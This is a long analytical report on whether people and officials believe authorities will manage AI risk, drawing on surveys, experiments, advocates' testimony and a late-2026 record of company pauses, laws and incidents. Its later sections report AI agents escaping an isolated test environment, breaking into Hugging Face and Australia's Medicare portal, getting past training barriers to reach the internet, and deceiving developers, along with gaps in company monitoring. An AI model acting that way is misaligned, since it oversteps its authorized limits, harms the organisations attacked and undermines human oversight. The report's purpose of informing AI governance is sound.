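Perceived risk was a stronger predictor than any kind of trust, at 0.49 for slowing AI and 0.59 for bans. Once the analysis controlled for perceived risk, trust in companies no longer predicted opposition to bans. Perhaps people who trust the companies see less danger and therefore less need for a ban, though seeing less danger could also lead people to trust the companies. The data are from 2023, and the swing between the parties since then suggests that trust in the government on AI can change quickly.

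### Trust in the technology: a survey in China

Some people may be calm because they trust the AI systems themselves. *Beyond Risk Reduction* (2026) used a face-to-face survey of 10,294 adults across China, conducted between October 2024 and February 2025. It measured four kinds of trust in automated technology: a general inclination to trust it, and beliefs that it is competent, benevolent and principled. Respondents also rated the technology's benefits and eight risks, in areas such as jobs, privacy and biased algorithms.

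All four kinds of trust were associated with seeing more benefits, but only one, the belief that automated systems were benevolent, was clearly associated with seeing less risk (coefficient −0.20). People with a general inclination to trust the technology saw slightly more risk (0.07). Believing that the systems were competent (0.02) or principled (−0.02) had no reliable association with perceived risk.

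*Beyond Risk Reduction* offers a plausible reason why an AI system's competence doesn't reassure people. A more capable system can do more useful work, but it may also have more influence and be harder to control. This reason may not apply to regulators, since a more capable regulator should make AI safer. Even so, the result resembles the earlier finding that government bodies' willingness to act seemed to matter more than their competence.

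People who accepted AI more readily also saw slightly more risk in it. The article suggests that where a trusted government leads AI regulation, people may feel protected and use AI despite knowing the risks. This is very close to the belief that authorities will manage AI risk. But the analysis didn't include trust in the government, so this explanation remains untested.

The main analysis also excluded people who answered "do not know" to important questions. This removed more than a third of the respondents, probably including many who knew least about AI, and left a sample of 6,617. Shepherd and Kay's theory is about such people. Among those who remained, people with lower scores for AI literacy saw less risk. Trust in the authorities might have reassured them, or they might never have heard of the risks.

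### Differences between countries

In June 2025, half of Americans said that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that concern was lower in many of the 24 other countries surveyed. The American polls are therefore a poor guide to how many people elsewhere believe that authorities will manage AI risk.

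The accounting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne surveyed 48,340 adults in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. People in emerging economies tended to trust AI more. Kiss and Rosa-García (2025), in *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, compared the national averages with the Economist Intelligence Unit's 0-to-10 democracy index and found that people in less democratic countries accepted AI more and thought it more trustworthy. After adjusting for age, education, income and knowledge of AI, they estimate that a country five points lower on the index scores about 0.2 to 0.3 points higher on the survey's scales. The result for trust in AI was in the same direction but was no longer statistically significant after these adjustments.

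Kiss and Rosa-García cite system justification as one of three theories that could explain this. If people learn to defend institutions that don't explain their decisions, they may also tolerate unexplained decisions by AI systems. The other two theories are that people get used to opaque decisions, and that some societies teach deference to authority. Kiss and Rosa-García did not measure any of these in their working paper. They didn't measure acceptance of opacity either, since the survey questions were about accepting and trusting AI more generally.

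The pattern may have more ordinary explanations. People may like AI because their economy has been growing fast, or hesitate to criticise a technology that an authoritarian government promotes. The pattern persisted when Kiss and Rosa-García left out China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, so these four countries alone don't explain it. But a comparison of 47 national averages can't show that the individuals who defend their political system are the ones who accept AI. Adding each country's average on the general system justification scale wouldn't fix this, because those averages aren't reliably comparable. It would be better to give the same people within each country both the scale and the questions about AI.

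People can welcome AI without believing that the authorities are managing it. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026), a preprint based on provisional World Values Survey data from 40,960 people in 24 countries, distinguishes two reasons people might welcome AI. They may expect legitimate institutions to govern it responsibly, or they may hope it will replace officials and other people they distrust. The survey asked only whether AI is good or bad for humanity, so it can't show which reason people have.

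Flanders and Nungsari found that general optimism about science and technology was the strongest predictor of a favourable view overall and among the leading predictors in every country. People might be optimistic because they find the idea of progress comforting, as compensatory control theory suggests, or because vaccines and mobile phones have improved their lives.

Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026), in *Support for AI in Public Administration*, found that people in Britain and Japan who trusted their government were more willing to let it use AI in its administrative work, while people who feared AI were less willing. This is trust in the government as a user of AI. A person could be happy for a computer to process their tax return and still doubt that anyone can restrain the companies that build the most powerful systems.

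### Job losses and trust in democracy

Experiments can show more than these comparisons because they change what people believe about AI. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) reports two experiments, with 1,202 people in Britain and 1,200 in the United States. Some participants read that AI would replace human workers, and others read that it would create jobs. Those who read about replacement reported less trust in democracy and were less willing to take part in political decisions about AI. An earlier preprint reported the same result from 400 Americans.

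This loss of trust is the opposite of what we would expect if threats lead people to defend the system. The prospect of losing one's job to a machine is threatening, and few workers can do much to prevent it, so it meets two of Kay and Friesen's conditions. Jost expects any backlash to come later, but these participants had already become less trusting when they answered, soon after reading about AI.

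The experiments compared a bad forecast with a good one, so part of the difference may have come from the good forecast raising trust. Either way, the more threatening forecast left people with less trust.

Defenders of the theory could reply that job losses are the wrong kind of threat. A virus or a terrorist attack comes from outside, and people can unite behind their leaders against it. If AI replaces workers, it will be because companies chose to use it and governments let them, so people have an obvious reason to blame the system. But many people who warn about catastrophic AI risk also say that companies are building something dangerous and governments are allowing it. If the public reacts to these warnings as it did to the news about jobs, its trust in the authorities will fall rather than rise.

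The University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* says it did not examine the psychological mechanism, so we don't know whether participants felt less in control of their lives, as compensatory control theory would require. Trust in democracy is also different from confidence that a regulator can manage a risk, since someone might lose faith in parliament and still trust the regulator's engineers.

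The participants' reduced willingness to take part in politics looks more like resignation than reassurance. Reassured people would be less willing to take part because they trusted the authorities more, but these participants trusted democracy less. Survey answers from 37,079 people in 38 European countries showed a similar pattern. Those who thought AI replaced workers were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology, even after adjusting for political and social background.

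*Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* reports that the largest group in its survey, 37.5%, expected AI to have a range of harmful economic effects, such as lower wages and fewer jobs. People who expected AI to replace workers tended to favour taxing and regulating it. But people can want political action without planning to join in, and someone who supports a tax on AI may doubt that going to a meeting about it would make any difference.

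### An experiment on AI risk

None of these studies made people feel more helpless about AI and then asked whether a regulator could manage it. The experiment suggested earlier would do this by giving some people a plain account of AI and others a technical one. A fuller version would also vary how near the danger seems, because a wish for comfort should be strongest when a catastrophe may come soon.

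The experiment would have four groups. Two would read that a catastrophe might happen within a few years, and two that it was probably decades away. In each pair, one group would read the plain account and the other the technical one. Forecasters disagree enough about AI that the experimenters could quote real forecasts to everyone and explain the disagreement afterwards. All participants would read the same description of a regulator, so that no group learned more than another about the regulator's abilities.

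Participants would then rate how able the regulator is to manage the danger and, separately, how much it wants to. The experimenters would offer them two short reports on the regulator, with headlines showing that one was critical and the other favourable. Participants could read either, both or neither, and the experimenters would record what they opened. Half would make this choice before rating the regulator, which would avoid the problem with the order of Shepherd and Kay's questions. Finally, participants could ask for help with writing to a politician about AI.

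The table shows what each explanation predicts when AI seems harder to understand and the danger seems near, compared with when AI seems simpler and the danger distant.

| Explanation | Regulator's rated ability | Interest in the critical report | Interest in the favourable report | Willingness to write to a politician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wish for comfort | Higher | Lower | Higher | Lower |
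| Reasonable reliance | Unchanged | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Resignation | Unchanged or lower | Lower | Lower | Lower |

People who want to trust the regulator and people who have given up might both avoid the critical report, so avoiding it would not be enough to show a wish for comfort. The favourable report helps to tell the two groups apart, because it would comfort the first but be of little use to the second. People who rely reasonably on experts should want to read both reports when the danger is near, because they then have more at stake.

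The experimenters would need many more participants than Shepherd and Kay had. Suppose the technical account raises the regulator's rating by 0.38 standard deviations when the danger is near and has no effect when it is distant. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, they would need about 870 people in total. If distance halves the effect instead of eliminating it, they would need about 3,500.

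Researchers should also run the experiment in more than one country and tell some participants that the regulator is a government agency and others that it is a panel of independent experts. If people who feel helpless turn only to those they already trust, as Gibbs and colleagues' work on compensatory control suggests, feeling helpless about AI may improve Americans' opinion of the panel but not of the agency. An experiment that asked only about the government would then miss the effect.

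## Testimony: what people who work on AI say about the assumption

Pollsters rarely reach ministers and their advisers, so much of what we know about officials' views of AI risk comes from the people who meet them. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who co-founded CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, describes his meetings with officials in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), which he posted on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites popular with people who worry about AI. He writes that the officials' implicit belief is "surely the people building it know how to make it safe". He wants them to know that there are "no hidden adults in the room". He calls their belief false because the companies themselves have said that nobody yet knows how to control systems far more capable than people.

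This is very close to the reassuring belief, but Segerie is summarizing what officials seem to assume and doesn't quote any official saying it. He draws on two years of work with European and international institutions, but doesn't say how many meetings that involved. His companion post, *The invisible side of AI governance* (2026), mentions ministers' offices in Paris, the EU's AI Office, the OECD and United Nations forums.

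Segerie wants people who work on AI risk to do less research and more advocacy. He estimates that the United States has about 3.6 AI governance researchers for every advocate, and would prefer equal numbers or even three advocates for every researcher. He runs a think tank that does this kind of advocacy and tells readers to discount his views for that reason.

Much of what Segerie describes is ignorance. He ranks policymakers by level. At Level 0 they know that serious people think there is a big problem, and at Level 3 they push for safety even at some cost to themselves. He roughly estimates that at least a third of the policymakers he has met at international forums are below Level 0. Someone who has never heard that AI could cause a catastrophe can hardly be reassured that the companies are preventing one. They may assume that AI companies know how to make their products safe, as most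 of us assume about the makers of lifts and refrigerators.

The estimate also depends on which policymakers Segerie meets. If he seeks out offices that nobody has briefed, unaware policymakers might be twice as likely as others to meet him, and a third of the people he meets could be unaware even if only 20% of all policymakers were. If unaware policymakers are instead half as likely to meet him, because they see no reason to, the same one-third share in his meetings would mean that 50% of all policymakers are unaware.

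Segerie's figures for the US Congress are easier to check. He counts 40 members, about 7%, who have publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people), up from a handful in early 2023. He says the number has doubled roughly every five and a half months, but that can't be true of the whole period, because even a count of one in early 2023 would then have grown to well over 100 by mid-2026.

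The officials he meets also don't seem to trust AI companies much. After Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, people in ministers' offices asked him whether it was "just hype". They began to take the risk of cyberattacks more seriously, but they remained suspicious of Anthropic, and most did not start worrying about losing control of AI. Officials who think the danger is hype are more like climate sceptics than like people who trust the authorities.

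Officials who assume that the companies have solved the problem may have picked this up from the companies. Segerie cites Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, which counted 97 meetings that senior European Commission officials held on AI in 2023. Of these, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Officials who hear mostly from companies will tend to see the product as the companies do, whether or not they find that view comforting.

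### What happens when officials hear the warning

Gabriel Alfour, who devised a campaign to brief politicians for the advocacy group ControlAI, believes that officials are simply uninformed and that telling them about the danger should change their minds fairly easily. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) writes that most policymakers and members of the public have not heard of extinction risks from AI, and that other organisations wrongly act as if the difficulty were persuading them. Another LessWrong post, *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance*, reports his account of how ControlAI emailed British MPs and Lords without an introduction and got 60 meetings. Twenty of the politicians then signed a statement that took the risk of extinction seriously.

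We would expect people who need to believe that somebody is handling AI to resist more than these 20 politicians did. But politicians who accept a meeting with an unknown campaign group are probably more open-minded than those who delete the email, and signing a statement is easy. The other 40 may have disagreed, wanted to avoid publicity, or preferred not to think about it.

Segerie is less hopeful about single conversations. He cites a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations with canvassers moved people's attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, and he expects a half-hour meeting with a minister's chief of staff to achieve almost nothing. He thinks people have to hear the same message several times from independent sources. A busy person with twenty other priorities will forget most of what one visitor says, so a meeting could have little effect even without a motive to hold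 on to a comforting belief.

Advocates could learn more by asking officials a few written questions before each briefing, such as who they think checks AI systems for dangerous abilities and how well those checks are done. ControlAI has briefed more than 140 British lawmakers, and their written answers would have been better evidence than anyone's memory of the mood in those meetings.

### Worried people who keep quiet

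An official may also conclude that all is well because the people who should be raising the alarm are silent. Segerie describes a joint submission to an international consultation by about ten civil society organisations, most of which had signed an appeal for international limits on AI. They privately took catastrophic risk seriously, but feared that officials would dismiss a submission that named a risk those officials didn't believe in. The final text therefore named no risks, and CeSIA declined to sign it.

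CeSIA had also been discreet. It had removed the page about risks from its website, which Segerie now regrets. A commenter named Benjamin pointed out that a politician's assistant who had just heard about extinction risk from another group would probably think that if the danger were real, CeSIA would mention it.

The assistant's reasoning would be sensible, and it wouldn't depend on a wish for comfort. But as the earlier example with invented numbers showed, silence is reassuring only if people who see a problem usually speak up, and here some of the people who saw it had decided not to.

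Silence about loss of control is also hard to measure. Segerie's team searched 1,534 written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance and found the word "takeover" in only one. A reader then used an AI model to search by meaning instead of exact words and found that 108 submissions (7%) raised loss of control or something similar. Segerie replied that only about nine described it as a threat to humanity's survival or its control over its own future. Even a count of nine doesn't show that the other organisations think someone else is dealing with the problem, since many work on different subjects and some may have kept their concerns private.

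The public seems less trusting than the officials Segerie describes. Another commenter, a professional advocate who helps run a regular survey of American opinion, reported that 77% of respondents thought AI was already behaving, or was likely to behave, in ways its developers did not intend. Few people who believe this can also be confident that those developers know how to make AI safe.

### Earlier arguments that nobody has it in hand

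People suspected that nobody was in charge before today's chatbots existed. In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked when we should expect society to have already solved a problem. An amateur who thinks a large company's shares are obviously underpriced is almost certainly wrong, because thousands of professionals would profit by noticing first. But Yudkowsky's wife had severe winter depression that ordinary light boxes didn't cure, and he wondered whether far more light would help. He could find no study that had tried it, so he filled their home with bright bulbs, which seemed to work.

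Yudkowsky gives three reasons why an obvious solution may go untried, none of which applies to a trader who spots a mispriced share. The people who could act may gain nothing by it, may be unable to tell good advice from bad, or may be stuck in an arrangement that nobody can improve alone.

All three plausibly apply to AI. A company that delays a product to make it safer bears all the losses from the delay, while everyone shares the benefit. Officials who can't evaluate an AI system have trouble judging which experts to believe. And a company or country that slows down alone may fall behind. These obstacles make "someone must have thought of this" a much weaker argument about AI safety than about share prices. They don't prove that institutions will fail, since governments have overcome similar ones with aircraft and medicines.

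Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the point more personally in his 2024 book-length essay, *Situational Awareness*. He writes that children imagine heroic scientists, capable soldiers and calm leaders will take over when things get serious. He concluded that no such people were coming and that a few people behind the scenes were desperately trying to hold things together.

Aschenbrenner predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running some kind of project to build the most advanced AI, and he thought it should. But he doubted that a team of experts already existed, ready to take over. A government can take charge of AI without having anyone who knows what to do, though people who hold the reassuring belief tend not to separate the two. Like Segerie, Aschenbrenner had a stake in the subject, having started an investment firm focused on AI.

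### The case that society will respond

In 2023 Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at the forecasting institute Epoch AI, argued that people who worried about AI were making the opposite mistake. He wrote that their stories about the future usually assumed an "inattentive humanity" that would ignore the danger until it was too late. In one story, an AI-designed virus killed about 1,000 people and dropped out of the news within days. Barnett agreed with a critic who found this implausible, because people react more strongly to harm from a new, poorly understood technology than to familiar harms such as oil spills.

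Barnett also cited the events of a single year as evidence. President Joe Biden had signed an executive order on AI safety, Britain had hosted an international summit, Congress had held hearings, and leading AI scientists had signed a statement that mentioned extinction. All this had happened while AI was still relatively harmless and had hardly affected the economy, so governments would presumably give it more attention if it became dangerous. Barnett thought that impressive new language models had prompted most of the response so far, and that campaigning by people already worried about AI had mattered less.

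Barnett expected the response to continue because people think ahead and often listen to experts, because AI would improve visibly over years, giving researchers time to demonstrate its failures, and because hardly anyone needs persuading that it would be bad for AI to kill everyone. He estimated a 60% to 90% chance that, before 2035, the United States would adopt sensible requirements to test the most powerful models for deception.

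Barnett still had worries. He worried more about clumsy regulation than about a lack of it, citing a 1998 US copyright law whose ban on bypassing digital locks may have discouraged legitimate security research. He also thought that some problems, such as a slow drift in the values of future AI systems, might go unsolved. His position is a case of reasonable reliance, or at least an attempt at it, because he named his evidence and made a forecast that events could prove wrong.

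President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. Anyone whose confidence rested mainly on that order should have become less confident. But Barnett had predicted several things, and they have fared differently:

| What Barnett expected in 2023 | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI improves visibly over years, and researchers demonstrate its failures | Largely correct, though progress may now be speeding up |
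| The public becomes more afraid of the technology | Correct in the United States |
| Governments adopt broad safety rules and tighten them as AI improves | Partly correct; the European Union passed strict rules, while the US government rolled some back |
| The US requires sensible tests for deception before 2035 | Undecided |

The best new evidence for Barnett's view comes from an opponent, Segerie, who concedes that Mythos and the meeting between Anthropic and the White House that followed may have raised political awareness of cyber risk more than all the civil society groups together. We would expect this if governments respond mainly to what AI can do. But these events did little to raise awareness of other dangers. In a companion post, Segerie also insists that much of AI policy exists because people inside institutions, mostly unknown to the public, kept working for it. If so, an outside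 observer could easily mistake their work for something society does by default.

Demonstrating a failure has also been less decisive than Barnett hoped. According to Segerie, people who worked on AI safety used to agree that if a model deceived its developers about its goals, work on such models would have to stop. Anthropic then published research in which a model did much the same, and within days experts were arguing about whether it counted.

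Timing is another difficulty, because Barnett's forecast gives the United States until 2035. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. If Amodei is close to right, Barnett's forecast could be correct and the rules would still come too late.

### Companies and governments point to each other

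On 17 June 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the leaders of the G7 countries at a lunch, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." The press was not present, but Axios' *New global order* (2026) reports the remark, and The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026) carries excerpts that OpenAI released. Altman also said that technologists have special knowledge about AI but no special wisdom about humanity, and that citizens should make the rules.

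The speech directly contradicted any assumption among officials that the companies have AI under control, and it came from the head of one of those companies. But OpenAI also wanted people to read it. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* points out that the companies would benefit commercially if countries regulated AI in the same way. A listener may also find it reassuring that the man building the technology sounds so responsible.

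Altman and his rivals disagreed on what governments should do. He called for an international forum to set testing standards, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted a standards body led by the United States, and Amodei urged democracies to stay united. TechRound reports that no specific framework emerged from the summit. Segerie says the G7's ministerial declaration covered cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction but left out loss of control. He also says that some people in charge of AI in a government didn't know what a jailbreak is (a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards). Such people would struggle to take on the responsibilities Altman described, even if they were willing.

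In July 2026 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that asked the US government to act. The signers evidently did not assume their employers could deal with the problem alone. We can't tell from the letter what their colleagues thought, since people who sign open letters are rarely typical.

Two months later, Amodei (2026) took up the letter's phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he argues that companies must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. His reasons are that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He thinks a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could have caused a catastrophe, and that every company should act as if the incident had happened to it.

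Amodei's plan has three steps, and companies can complete only the first without help. Each company would let independent evaluators work inside it with much the same access as employees. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not others followed. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, but Amodei says some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

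Amodei doesn't expect governments to act quickly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, written a few months before his September essay, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. Later in the September essay, in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he says that laws take time and that companies should meanwhile set standards voluntarily.

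Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk all supported the proposal, but the two governments whose help it most needed did not. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold China back. Trump seems to have thought that losing the race was the greater danger. His answer doesn't suggest that he was relying on the companies to keep AI safe.

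The situation resembles diffusion of responsibility, except that governments and companies can hear each other. After the summer of 2026, an official who still assumed that the companies could manage AI by themselves had to either ignore their chief executives' statements or decide that the statements were insincere.

There are reasons to doubt this testimony. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public. A company in the lead may lose less than its rivals if everyone slows down. Karpf mainly objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and he thinks we should take Amodei's warnings seriously enough to stop trusting him with so much power.

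By November, Amodei (2026) was asking for more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines legislation that would require companies to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, accept embedded evaluators, and limit how fast AI improves, including how far it can improve itself. He also reports that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

In the same essay, Amodei writes more reassuringly that the risks depend on the choices people make, and that with the right choices "we can make them very small". Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and that Anthropic's strategy makes sense only if it is true. Readers could quote Amodei to support either the belief that someone competent is in charge or the belief that nobody is.

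## The record: what companies and governments had in place by late 2026

By December 2026, company reports, government documents and a lawsuit made it possible to check the three claims behind the reassuring belief: that the authorities know of the danger, are trying to manage it, and are able to. Most of the evidence concerns AI agents that broke into computer systems. Such break-ins are a much smaller danger than the catastrophes that worry people most, but companies had rules for them and governments had warned about them, so they show how both handle a danger they expected.

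### Who knew of the danger

OpenAI's internal safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets thresholds for dangerous abilities. According to a news story republished by the office of US Rep. Ted Lieu, a model reaches the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it could attack well-defended systems on its own, without instructions on how to do it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached this threshold. A White House official says in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the company "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay the release. The US government therefore knew of the possible danger at least partly because OpenAI chose to tell it.

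The British government had its own source of information, the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. On 4 August the institute reported that Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had taken a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access and that the model was running without its usual cyber safeguards. The report is good evidence of government awareness, because a public body observed the behaviour directly. The incident also suggests that testing a dangerous model is risky.

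By late May 2026 the Australian Government had warned its agencies in an advisory that advanced AI was creating a "vulnerability storm" by making known weaknesses and outdated systems more dangerous. Digital Watch's *Australia warns of serious frontier AI cyber risks* reports that an annex urged agencies to replace or isolate such systems. A few weeks later, before officials had fixed the problem, an OpenAI agent broke into an older government data portal.

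Authorities that know about cyberattacks may know less about other dangers from AI. The Strategist's *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* argues that Australia has regulators for AI in medicine and aviation, but that "no one is responsible" for the risks of general-purpose AI. Segerie similarly complained that the G7 declaration covered cyberattacks but not loss of control. By September, though, at least one senior minister, Australia's deputy prime minister Richard Marles, was describing the problem as one of control. "It wasn't asked to. That's our concern here," he said of the agent, as quoted in KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026).

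### Pauses and promises

A company can easily say that it cares about safety, so its sacrifices are better evidence of effort. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). Its largest planned training run was still on hold. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any of its development over safety. The company also extended its monitoring, which it estimates takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

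A second pause came after a model in training got past OpenAI's barriers on 20 September and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the company's later account. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests.

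Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and, for several weeks, stopped the riskier parts of their reinforcement learning. Earlier in 2026 it had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It then delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. Amodei also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

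These pauses are evidence of effort, but outsiders can't easily check them. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see the day it starts. Meanwhile the company kept releasing products, including two models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Even this critic believes that Anthropic delayed something, because its prospectus mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. The pause was also partial. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, which made up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

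Company promises were a poor guide to what the companies did. Anthropic had once committed to pausing training if a model's abilities outran the company's ability to control it, but it dropped this pledge in February 2026. That was a reason to doubt that Anthropic would pause, yet it paused some of its training that summer. OpenAI's framework did commit it to pausing development if a model reached the Critical threshold, and the company paused when Astra came close. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI then announced it would revise the framework. The new rules may well be stricter, but a company can also relax rules it writes for itself.

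A pause can also be a sign that a company isn't yet able to train its next model safely. Amodei explained the delay by saying that Anthropic wanted "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). A reader can reasonably conclude that Anthropic is careful, but also that in November 2026 one of the leading companies didn't think it was ready to train its next model.

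### What the law required

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots. It can demand information from companies, evaluate their models and fine them. These powers are probably the best legal support for the belief that authorities will manage AI risk, because the Commission doesn't have to wait for a company to volunteer information. But they will do little unless the Commission has people who can evaluate the models.

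In the United States, the states have led on AI regulation. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has passed a law that requires audits starting in 2028, which will be too late if Amodei is right about how soon AI agents could take over the internet.

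The federal government had a voluntary agreement instead of a law. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. No court can enforce it, but it may have had some effect. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to assess its models and safeguards, and said that this supported its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

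One of the four, Apollo Research, planned to have six people work inside OpenAI for four months and look for signs that models covertly work against their developers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues they fall short of Altman's promise in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. A regulator could have insisted on that access. Amodei says only a law would make all companies comply with safety measures.

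Governments can also use older laws. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. He accuses the company of creating a public nuisance by developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, and wants a judge to order it to change its practices and give up the profits from them. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) also reports the company's reply that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI company has identified. A state can therefore try to force a company to act, but Bonta sued four months after the breach and still has to prove his claims.

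Australia had even fewer rules to apply. The agent that broke into the government portal violated no existing Australian law, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, and the police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review and announced plans for an AI safety regulator. The plans, which were still proposals at the end of the year, would require companies to allow independent evaluation of their models and report rogue behaviour quickly or face significant penalties, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*.

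In late 2026, governments had begun to act on AI risk, but anyone who believed that a government agency inspected every powerful AI system before its release was wrong about both the United States and Australia.

### Two breaches and who noticed them

The two best-documented incidents of 2026 are the most direct evidence on the ability to manage AI risk. In the first, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment meant to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to solve their test tasks. In the second, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got past the barriers on Australia's Medicare statistics portal, a public website run by the agency Services Australia, and reached some private files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

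| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal (Australian dates) |
|---|---|---|
| The breach | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face, by 16 July | OpenAI, by 12 August |
| When OpenAI knew its agents were probably responsible | 20 July | By 12 August |
| When OpenAI told the organisation affected | 20 July | 10 September |
| When other authorities learned of it | By 16 July, when Hugging Face had told law enforcement | 15 September (national cyber centre); about 19 September (prime minister's office) |
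| When the public learned of it | 16 July (the attack); 21 July (OpenAI's part in it) | 24 September |

The Hugging Face dates come from the technical report by OpenAI and from The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Most of the Medicare dates come from emails and text messages that the Australian government released to parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) summarizes. (The news story that KBIA carried in September put that breach in July.)

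Hugging Face caught and contained the attack without knowing who was behind it. Fortune (2026) reports that on 17 July OpenAI wrote to the company as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, OpenAI noticed suspicious activity inside its own systems. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI then asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, learned that it had already done so, and realised that the two incidents were the same.

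OpenAI could have known sooner. The activity that led to the breach had begun in May, and the company saw warning signs weeks before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and concedes that it did not monitor every training run or test in which models used tools. Bonta alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and that this was one of 80 known incidents (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Whether or not these allegations are true, OpenAI learned what its agents had done only after Hugging Face had detected and stopped them.

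OpenAI found the Medicare breach before anyone in the Australian government did, but only because it went back over billions of past tests and training runs. It then took about four weeks to email a warning to an inbox for public tip-offs. When Marles met Altman earlier in September, about a week before the email, OpenAI had not yet formally told the government.

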